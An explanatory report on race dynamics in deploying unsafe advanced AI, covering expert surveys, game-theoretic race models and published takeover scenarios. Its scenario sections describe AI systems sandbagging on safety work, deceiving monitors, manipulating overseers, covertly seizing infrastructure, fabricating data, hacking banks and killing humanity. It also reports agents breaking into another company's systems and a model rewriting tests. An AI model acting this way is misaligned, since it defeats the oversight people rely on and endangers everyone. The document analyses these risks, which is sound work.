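# Rushed deployment of unsafe advanced AI: how it could unfold, the harms on the way, and whether early AI could prevent the worst

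## What a rush to deploy unsafe AI means, and the outcomes it can have

A rushed deployment of unsafe AI happens when a company or a state puts a powerful AI system to work before it has good reason to think the system is safe, because it expects a rival to get there first. The worry is mostly about advanced systems that can carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, write software and do scientific research, including research on AI itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists such competition as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape human control. It describes the competition as a structural problem, in which competitors can end up deploying unsafe systems even though the result is in nobody's interest.

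### The basic terms

A race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by moving faster than its rivals. It can happen even if nobody wants it, since two companies that would both prefer to test for another six months may still launch in the spring because each expects the other to. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the three big American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. Releases this close together are what one would expect in a race, but they do not show that any developer skipped a test to release sooner.

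A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm from a system, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release, limiting who can use it, monitoring what it does, and protecting it from theft. Deployment means putting a system to use, and it is unsafe when there is not yet good reason to think that the safeguards are adequate for what the system can do. Because this definition depends on the evidence at launch, an unsafe deployment may cause no harm, just as a driver with untested brakes may get home safely. A developer who keeps every existing safeguard can still drift into unsafe deployment by making each new system more capable than the last, because the old safeguards may not be adequate for the new capabilities.

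An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. A mild example would be a coding system that is told to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person intends the harm and the system may work exactly as designed. A rush makes both worse, because developers need time to find unintended goals and to block criminals. Grey and Segerie therefore treat race dynamics as an amplifier of other risks rather than a separate kind of harm.

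### Why use inside a developer counts

Deployment of advanced AI includes use within the developer's own organisation as well as public launch. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adapts a definition on which a developer deploys a system internally when it makes the system available only to its own organisation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that developers use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. During that time, staff test the new model and also use it in their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists these uses as writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models.

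The version of an AI system that a company uses internally can be more dangerous than the one it later releases to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. It also notes that an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers and change production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers may run internal systems under fewer safety constraints, but acknowledges that this is speculation because outside evidence is lacking. If so, developers would tend to discover faults only after something had failed.

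A developer has to run a model to learn whether it is safe, so internal use is not wrong in itself. The risk depends on how much the model can access or change while it runs. Letting a model edit the code that trains its successor is much riskier than having it answer test questions in a sealed environment. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all now address risks from internal use. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the New York law does not define "extensively", one of the terms that trigger its duties, and sets up no independent way to verify what developers report.

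By late 2026 AI companies' use of their own models had probably begun to speed up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and their dangers, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. It reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The models' judgment lagged behind in two other tests. For METR's wider update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are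 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

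### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, calls the central dilemma in deploying advanced AI the "deployment problem". He starts from three premises. AI systems that can do essentially all the work of advancing science and technology may arrive this century, perhaps quite soon. There is a serious risk that such systems will be misaligned. And it may be hard to tell whether a system is misaligned, because training that punishes dangerous behaviour might teach the system to hide it until people can no longer intervene.

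A developer that believes it is close to building such a system and wants to behave well may cause the disaster itself if it hurries, but if it holds back, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Even a developer with a powerful and safe system still has rivals working on systems that may not be safe. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger every runner. He hopes that cautious companies and governments will together stay strong enough to contain the reckless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing the worst harm. He does not simply advise cautious developers to quit, because the strongest systems would then probably belong to people who worry less about the risks.

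The argument is a good one, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of disaster from its own system at 2% and from a rival's at 10%. Going ahead lowers the total danger only if its system would neutralise the rival's at least about one time in five. If the developer has been too optimistic about its own system, and the real chance of disaster is 6%, it would have to neutralise the rival's system more than half the time. Karnofsky anticipates this bias, noting that people find it easy to believe that their own systems are the safer ones and that they should therefore go ahead. If every competitor believes this, the deployment problem gives them all a reason to hurry. Formal models of races make this result more precise.

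Commercial pressure is not enough to make AI systems safe. Customers will push a company to fix the faults they can see, but fixing the hidden ones too may take much more work. Karnofsky thinks the situation would be worrying even if making a system safe took only about 10% more effort than making it look safe, because so many developers might be able to build such systems, and it would be dangerous if even some of them skipped the extra work.

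### How experts rank competition among the risks

Specialists in AI risk take this pressure about as seriously as any other risk on their list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study had a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries and ran from September to November 2025, with 214 of them completing all three rounds. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their competence. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

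The study defines "competitive dynamics" as a race among developers or state-like actors that makes unsafe releases more likely. Its mean score of 3.49 tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competition by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). They put the chance at about 21% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

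The experts also judged a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts against AI risks. Here the figure for competition fell by more than half, to 7%, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons each fell to 12%. The drop for competition is weak evidence that races are fairly easy to control, because the scenario assumes away much of the problem. Everyone in it makes sensible efforts, but in a race each competitor loses ground by doing so. Saeri and colleagues also kept the description of the mitigations deliberately short, and concede that different experts may have pictured different policies.

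The absolute numbers deserve less trust than the ranking. Panel members were specialists in AI risk without a known record as forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Competition also causes harm largely through the other risks on the list, as when a hasty release helps someone build a weapon, so adding its percentage to theirs would count the same disaster twice. The study also defines "catastrophic" broadly, to include more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

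### Where a rush can lead

The world can get over a loss of $100 billion. It has got over events that killed millions. It cannot get over extinction, or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, and from here on "catastrophe" means only damage of that kind, on the scale of a civilisation and beyond undoing. (Usage varies. Grey and Segerie call a disaster that strikes about a tenth of humanity catastrophic if people can eventually recover from it, and keep "existential" for the permanent sort.) Serious damage that leaves societies able to respond, though perhaps less able than before, is intermediate harm. Recovery is a return to a state in which humans control AI systems and safeguards keep up with capabilities. A rush then has four possible courses:

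- No serious harm follows.
- Intermediate harm follows, and after it
  - recovery, or
  - catastrophe.
- Catastrophe follows with no visible harm before it.

Catastrophe can happen suddenly, when an AI system or the people using it do irreversible damage within days or weeks in a situation that had looked stable. It can also happen gradually, when many small losses of human control, each tolerable on its own, add up to a loss that nobody can reverse.

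A rushed deployment could well do no serious harm. The systems may prove easier to control than people feared, or thin safeguards may happen to be enough. But a lucky launch looks the same from outside as a safe one, and a developer who got away with haste has one more reason to hurry with the next system. That system will be more capable, and the full range of outcomes will be possible again.

Misaligned systems that can plan might cause a catastrophe without any earlier harm. Grey and Segerie describe the "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned throughout its training and reveals other priorities once it is deployed with enough capability to act on them. If that can happen, a long stretch of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A reasonable counterargument is that systems able to deceive their makers perfectly would presumably have clumsier predecessors,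 and someone would catch those trying. Whether that happens depends on how hard developers look and how much time passes between the clumsy system and the skilled one, and a race shortens that time.

Where intermediate harm does come first, much depends on whether it strengthens or weakens the capacity to respond. Harm can prompt people to act. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that the growth quickened after July, when its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But if harm leaves a government at war, or with citizens who no longer believe what officials tell them, that government will find it harder to agree on limits for AI and may want stronger AI sooner. Harm may also change nothing, leaving defences no stronger when the next system is deployed.

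It matters just as much whether protective uses of AI arrive before dangerous ones. Often the same capability serves both purposes. A system that finds security holes in software helps the owner who wants to patch them and the thief who wants to get in, so it matters who has it first, and for how long. Anthropic's November release shows one way to give vetted defenders a head start. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, went only to organisations that had passed a verification programme or were using it through an Anthropic security product. The head start lasts until a competitor releases an equally capable model without the restrictions.

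## Published scenarios of a rushed deployment

Several researchers have tried to find out how a rush could lead to these outcomes by writing stories with companies, dates and decisions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed one, *AI 2027*, for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They started from the present day, kept asking what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts before they had one they found plausible.

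### AI 2027 up to the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose domestic rivals are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because each improvement helps produce the next. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use, but the company's security is still too weak to stop a foreign state, and in February Chinese intelligence steals it. From then on DeepCent is close enough that any delay at OpenBrain seems to help China.

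In March OpenBrain gives up an important safeguard. Its earlier models reasoned in written English, which staff could read. Agent-3 also reasons in long lists of numbers, which carry more information than words but can't be interpreted by people. The change makes the model more capable, and nobody treats it as a safety decision.

By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make algorithmic progress about 50 times faster, and would speed it up more if they had enough computing power for their experiments. But its training mostly rewarded success at tasks, and except in a few areas where people could check the answers, it rewarded seeming honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 therefore wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It doesn't try to escape, but expects the company to let it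 design the next model and plans to make that model loyal to Agent-4.

The older Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was holding back on purpose. Tools that examine its internal activity also find it thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government joins the company's leaders on an oversight committee. The story then splits into two versions. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

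### Racing on, and large benefits before the end

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which soon manages the company's internal politics better than any person could and makes sure the committee never sees a reason to stop. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance of regaining control in December 2027.

Hardly anyone wants to regain it, because the next two years go so well. New medicines arrive every week in 2028, and by late 2029 most diseases are curable and poverty has ended. Safety researchers are ridiculed because none of the many disasters they predicted has happened. Meanwhile the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to begin an enormous arms build-up, and then to sign a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with a shared successor. The treaty is a deal between the two misaligned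 systems. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the AIs are in no hurry to attack and wait until they could survive without humans. This is another treacherous turn, drawn out over two years in which diseases are cured and wealth grows.

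Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote a shorter story with a similar plot, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025). It begins in early 2025 with AI systems that can operate computers. A company uses loops of self-improvement to train a much stronger model, U3, which soon automates the company's research. People worry that they cannot understand U3's reasoning, but competition between companies and between states leads them to ignore the problem. U3 appears cooperative while it covertly takes control of the company's infrastructure. The story's resemblance to *AI 2027* is only weak evidence for either scenario, since safety researchers read one another's work and share many assumptions.

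### Slowing down, with a lot of luck

If the committee votes to slow down, staff first cut the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. They bring in several dozen outside researchers and question isolated copies about the same past work. The copies' lies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English again, so people can follow its thinking and study what went wrong.

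Research slows, because Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, while Agent-4 had made it 70 times faster. To stay ahead of China, the president uses emergency powers over industry to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Researchers try many training methods, check the results by reading the models' reasoning, and by January 2028 have a model with the goals they intended. In April its descendant Safer-4 is far beyond human ability in every field. AIs have written most of the argument that it is safe. Some of the human researchers beg for more time and don't get it because DeepCent is too close, but Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

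Even the hopeful ending includes a robot arms race, a misaligned Chinese AI that betrays its own government, and a committee of executives and officials with control over the most powerful technology in existence. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published on the site of MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. By July 2026, Thomas Larsen, another co-author, was promoting a verified international slowdown lasting perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

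### Karnofsky's story of fixes that hide the problem

Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a series of AI failures and fixes, with no single leading company or decisive vote. It begins with customer-service bots that give false information or insult people. Companies successfully train them to stop, and some observers conclude that the market will ensure safety. A few years later, AI systems do much of the world's scientific research, and their misbehaviour is more serious. Some fabricate data to make a new algorithm look good, and others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. Companies again recreate the situations in which a system misbehaves and penalise it, and the incidents again become rarer.

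They don't find out why the number of known incidents is falling. The systems may have learned not to steal, or only to hide it better, and the number would fall either way. Karnofsky imagines an executive who extends the downward trend to zero and concludes that a larger model would be even safer. A colleague replies that the same trend would appear if the systems were becoming more patient and cunning. The colleague suggests waiting, asking for regulation, tightening security and spending more on reading the systems' internals. The executive rejects each suggestion, mostly because the company has to stay ahead of its competitors.

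This story, unlike the race ending, is full of visible harm. AIs inside a bank switch off its security so that others can rob it. A party for AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs have bribed or manipulated its members. People around the world call for a halt. By then AIs are managing company finances, helping to write laws and commanding drones. Developers improve the system behind each incident before anyone has understood what happened. People lose control gradually rather than on a particular date. Humanity then either dies out or lives under the direction of AIs.

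Karnofsky also thinks it possible that misalignment will turn out not to be much of a problem. A rush could still end in catastrophe even if every system does what its owner wants. An authoritarian government that got powerful AI a few months early might make its rule permanent, or companies might sell AI scientists to any buyer until almost anyone could build a weapon that nobody can defend against.

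### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, reviews several kinds of bad outcome: misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power in a few people, and a shift of power towards authoritarian states. Barak, a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI, expects things to go well on the whole. If they go badly, he guesses the result will be a "hot mess", in which troubles that societies could survive one at a time combine into something much worse. He compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

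In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for the customers who pay most. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only AI companies and security agencies can use the best systems. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, fuelled by one or two incidents in which an internal model acts in the outside world without permission. China stops releasing open models and begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

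Some of this is close to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Barak's example, the government reacts to the attack by withdrawing AI behind closed doors, which turns a bad year into an arms race. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, putting the country's computing power and talent into one closed project saves everyone. Barak wrote the review partly to argue that a measure against one danger can make another worse.

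### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Speed | Leading developers | Intermediate harm | Early AI used for protection | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race | Automated coding in March 2027, superintelligence within a year, takeover in 2030 | One American company, one Chinese company about two months behind | Theft of a model, some job losses, an arms build-up | Older models monitor newer ones until they are outclassed | Nearly everyone dies |
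| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown | Superintelligence in April 2028 | The same two, after the state closes five American rivals' projects | Similar, with open fear of war | Weaker models expose lies, and readable models help to align their successors | Humans keep control, in few hands |
| Karnofsky | No dates; the last stage may be very fast | Many companies | Faked research, theft, the capture of a small country | AI does safety research, with far less money than other work | AIs hold all the power |
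| Barak | No dates; some time in the 2030s, or a little earlier | Several companies, then two states | Job losses, inequality, a terrorist attack | None in the example | One state may strike first |

In these scenarios, visible harm can't be relied on to prompt an effective response. In the race ending, people trust the AI because they see no harm. In Karnofsky's story, there is plenty of visible harm, but the response is too slow. In Barak's scenario, the government responds quickly and makes things worse.

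Early AI has its greatest protective effect in *AI 2027*, where Agent-3 catches Agent-4. This happens before the story splits, so people get the same warning in both endings but respond to it differently. Even this is optimistic, since Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4.

### What a detailed story can show

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). Yet readers tend to find a story with names and dates easier to believe than a bare claim. Lifland says one reason for writing a scenario was that it feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument.

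He says that he and his co-authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, but then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. Speaking from memory, he gives the particular goals they chose for their AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Choosing the most likely event at every point would not work either. If a major upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that none happens, so a story written this way would never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* should have included more wild events, though each would have given critics another event to call absurd.

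A low probability for the story also doesn't mean a low probability for its ending, because other routes may lead to the same place. Nobody can get the odds of catastrophe, high or low, from a scenario. Writing one can test whether a chain of steps is coherent, and sometimes the attempt fails in an informative way. The best example is the failure to write a robust slowdown scenario, which suggests that a good outcome depends on luck if rivalry is as intense and alignment as hard as these authors assume. Readers who find that conclusion too gloomy can challenge those two assumptions.

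### How AI 2027 has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the first year of the AI 2027 scenario in February 2026. They compared real progress with each of their quantitative predictions and estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The exact figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories.

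Computing power grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast $18 billion, but its valuation was well below the forecast. The best score on a standard test of software engineering was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a forecast of 85%. AI also sped up research less than forecast, mainly because the forecast's starting estimate of how much it was already helping was too high.

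At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff period (from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at almost all mental work) would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move the takeoff period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal median forecasts for fully automated coding were later still, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

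The gap may since have narrowed on one measure. In the story, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's November estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was about twofold. The two numbers measure different things, however, because METR's baseline was an earlier period when staff already had AI to help them.

The grade covers the easier part of the forecast. *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026 and describes its later predictions as far less certain, because AI that speeds up its own development would change every trend. It says the growth in ability it predicts for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The graded trends in computing, coding and revenue also don't show whether an AI like Agent-4 would be misaligned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may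 expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

### Where critics think the chain breaks

Some critics doubt the takeoff. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. METR's estimate is already some evidence against the first prediction, although "meaningfully" is vague enough that the prediction could still hold.

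A broader objection is that AI is a normal technology, as electricity was. It may change almost everything, but over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new uses, and people have to learn what it is good for. Safeguards would then have time to catch up. *AI 2027* accepts much of this. In its scenario, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and new drugs are still approved slowly in 2028. But its takeoff happens inside one company's data centres, so it does not depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

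The disagreement is therefore about how far research can accelerate there before it runs out of computing power for experiments. "AI 2027" allows for this limit: a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. If the limit is much tighter than that, the events the scenario places in 2027 would take many years. The normal-technology view also gives good reason to doubt the later chapters, in which factories turn out a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. It is a much weaker objection to Barak's example, which needs only job losses, one terrorist attack and two frightened governments.

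Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories of a sudden escape, but less likely than he once might have, because today's models seem to be misaligned only in a limited way. A model may cheat at its task or break obvious rules to finish it, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly working on something else. If this "bounded misalignment" lasts, one AI can safely monitor another because they share no hidden aim, and Agent-4's plan for its successor never starts. Barak admits that scheming could still appear in more capable models. He also expects that once AI helps to build AI, misalignment will either grow or shrink from one version to the next, because it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly level. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink if they invest enough.

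The grading also casts doubt on the hopeful ending. OpenBrain can slow down in October 2027 because its American rivals are months behind and the president then shuts down their projects. Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimate that the top American companies are zero to two months apart. A company that spent a few months rebuilding its best model would probably lose the lead before a president could act, and the rival system that overtook it might be no safer than the one the company had switched off.

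## Why competing developers go faster than they would together choose

A small example with invented numbers shows how a race can happen even if nobody wants it.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading the AI market. Each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a developer that rushes alone has an 80% chance. A disaster would leave no prize for anyone. The chance of disaster is 10% if both developers are careful, 25% if one rushes and 40% if both do. A developer's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster and by the developer's chance of winning.

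| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is careful | 45 | 15 |
| The developer rushes | 60 | 30 |

Rushing is worth 15 more to each developer whatever its rival does. So both rush, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 45 it would have had if neither had rushed.

When one developer starts to rush, the added danger lowers each developer's expected payoff by 7.5. Rushing also improves the rusher's odds of winning, which shifts 22.5 from its rival to itself. The rusher therefore gains 15, and the rival loses 30. The rusher bears only half the loss from the danger it creates, and the 22.5 is a transfer that adds nothing to the total. If the two could make a binding choice together, they would choose to be careful, because one of them gets the prize at any speed and rushing only adds danger.

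This depends on how much the developers lose in a disaster. In the example they lose only the prize, but the people who run AI companies would not survive human extinction either. If each developer counts disaster as an extra loss of more than 100, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a serious objection to the example, but developers who underestimate the danger can still both rush when both would do better by being careful. Suppose the extra loss is 200, but both believe that each rusher adds 5 percentage points of danger when the truth is 15. Both will rush, expecting to break even, but their true expected payoff is −50. It would have been 25 if both had been careful.

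### Choosing safety once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) formally models developers who decide once how much safety to give up for speed. They have less reason to be safe when arriving first matters more.

In such a race, knowing more about one's rivals can raise the danger, as another invented example shows. Two teams differ in skill by up to 0.8 in either direction, with every gap in that range equally likely. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system does no harm if it wins. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the faster team wins. Each team cares only about winning safely.

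If neither team knows how their skills compare, a small cut in safety makes winning only slightly more likely. Each does best with a safety level of 0.8 if the other does the same, so the danger is 20%. If both teams know the gap in skill, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping its safety to zero, so the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead to stay ahead. The average lead is 0.4, so the average danger rises to 60%. The danger is greatest when the teams are evenly matched, because each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, until neither has any safety left.

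Each team in this example moves only once. If the teams could watch each other and respond, the same knowledge might help them hold back.

### When mutual restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any moment change how fast they advance their AI. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than a firm's full speed. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. The hazard stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises.

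The firms can race, which means going at full speed forever. Or they can pace, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capability frontier (the level of the most capable system) advances. Under pacing, two level firms that have reached the threshold keep in step with it, and a firm in the lead may pause to let its rival catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask which of these patterns is an equilibrium, a state in which neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour alone. The answer depends on the hazard:

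- If it is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is intermediate, both are equilibria.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The boundaries depend on how progress affects each firm's profit. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed. Racing then gives a firm 1 − *g* more speed than pacing. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace, so both prefer racing together when the hazard is below that figure. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, so slowing down against a rival that never slows is worthwhile only if the hazard is above this second figure.

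The opening example behaves in much the same way if it is made more dangerous. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% with one rusher and 65% with two. Rushing alone now yields 40, less than the 45 each developer gets when both are careful, so neither has a reason to start rushing. But a careful developer facing a rusher gets only 10 and would get 17.5 by rushing too, so if both are already rushing, neither has a reason to stop. If the chance of disaster with two rushers rises to 85%, rushing against a rusher yields 7.5, which is less than the 10 from being careful.

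In the intermediate range, the firms' problem is mainly one of expectations. Fudenberg and Koh give a case with α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half of full speed. This puts the range's boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and they set the hazard at 0.9. From a level start, their formulas give each firm a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing, so neither firm can reach the better outcome alone.

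A hazard in the low range is low only relative to the profits from going faster, and firms that race forever under a hazard that never falls will eventually meet disaster. They accept this because distant profits count for little today and because a disaster would cost them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account.

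Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because it lowers both boundaries. Patience favours pacing too, but secrecy works against it. In a version of the model where rivals learn of a new capability only when a firm deploys it, a firm can speed up unnoticed. If safety progresses at half of full speed and the delay is a year, that firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the intermediate range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. AI companies do use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so the problem is real, but nobody has measured how long a delay pacing could withstand.

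### Waiting for the rival to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with these remarks and ask what makes such an agreement so hard to get.

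Here two firms develop at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Building more advanced technology is dangerous but using existing technology is not, so once both firms have stopped they can enjoy their profits safely. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will race. Beyond that limit, further progress is not worth the danger even to a firm whose rival has stopped, so a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

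Two firms may keep racing when neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Suppose each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the rival finds out, the first firm to stop loses ground and still faces the danger from the rival's work. If the delays are long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach one.

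Faster news that a rival has stopped removes the endless race, but each firm now wants the other to stop first, because the second to stop ends up with the more advanced technology. The result is a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and each hopes the other will give in. Fudenberg and Koh show that this war must be short if the news is fast, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can build before it learns that the rival has stopped.

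Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In their numerical example it has to be very strong. Taking their unit of time as a year, and supposing that news takes two years on average to arrive, disaster is certain only if each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. But the example assumes a hazard high enough to bring disaster within about a year on average. If the hazard is roughly half as high, so that stopping is only just worthwhile, the same formulas put the threshold at about 44%. Rival companies or states could easily distrust each other that much.

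Better information can also make things worse before it makes them better. When news is fast, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. In the same example, with trust at about 8%, both firms can stop together if the average delay in news is longer than about 28 months. If the delay is between 7 and 28 months, they always race to disaster. Restraint becomes possible again below 7 months. Anyone who calls for more openness between AI companies therefore has to say what the companies should be able to see, and how soon.

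### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In the opening example, a developer rushes partly because others would share the harm if something went wrong, and partly because it can take the prize from them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much each reason matters during the takeoff period. In its model, three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they avoid one, a single developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

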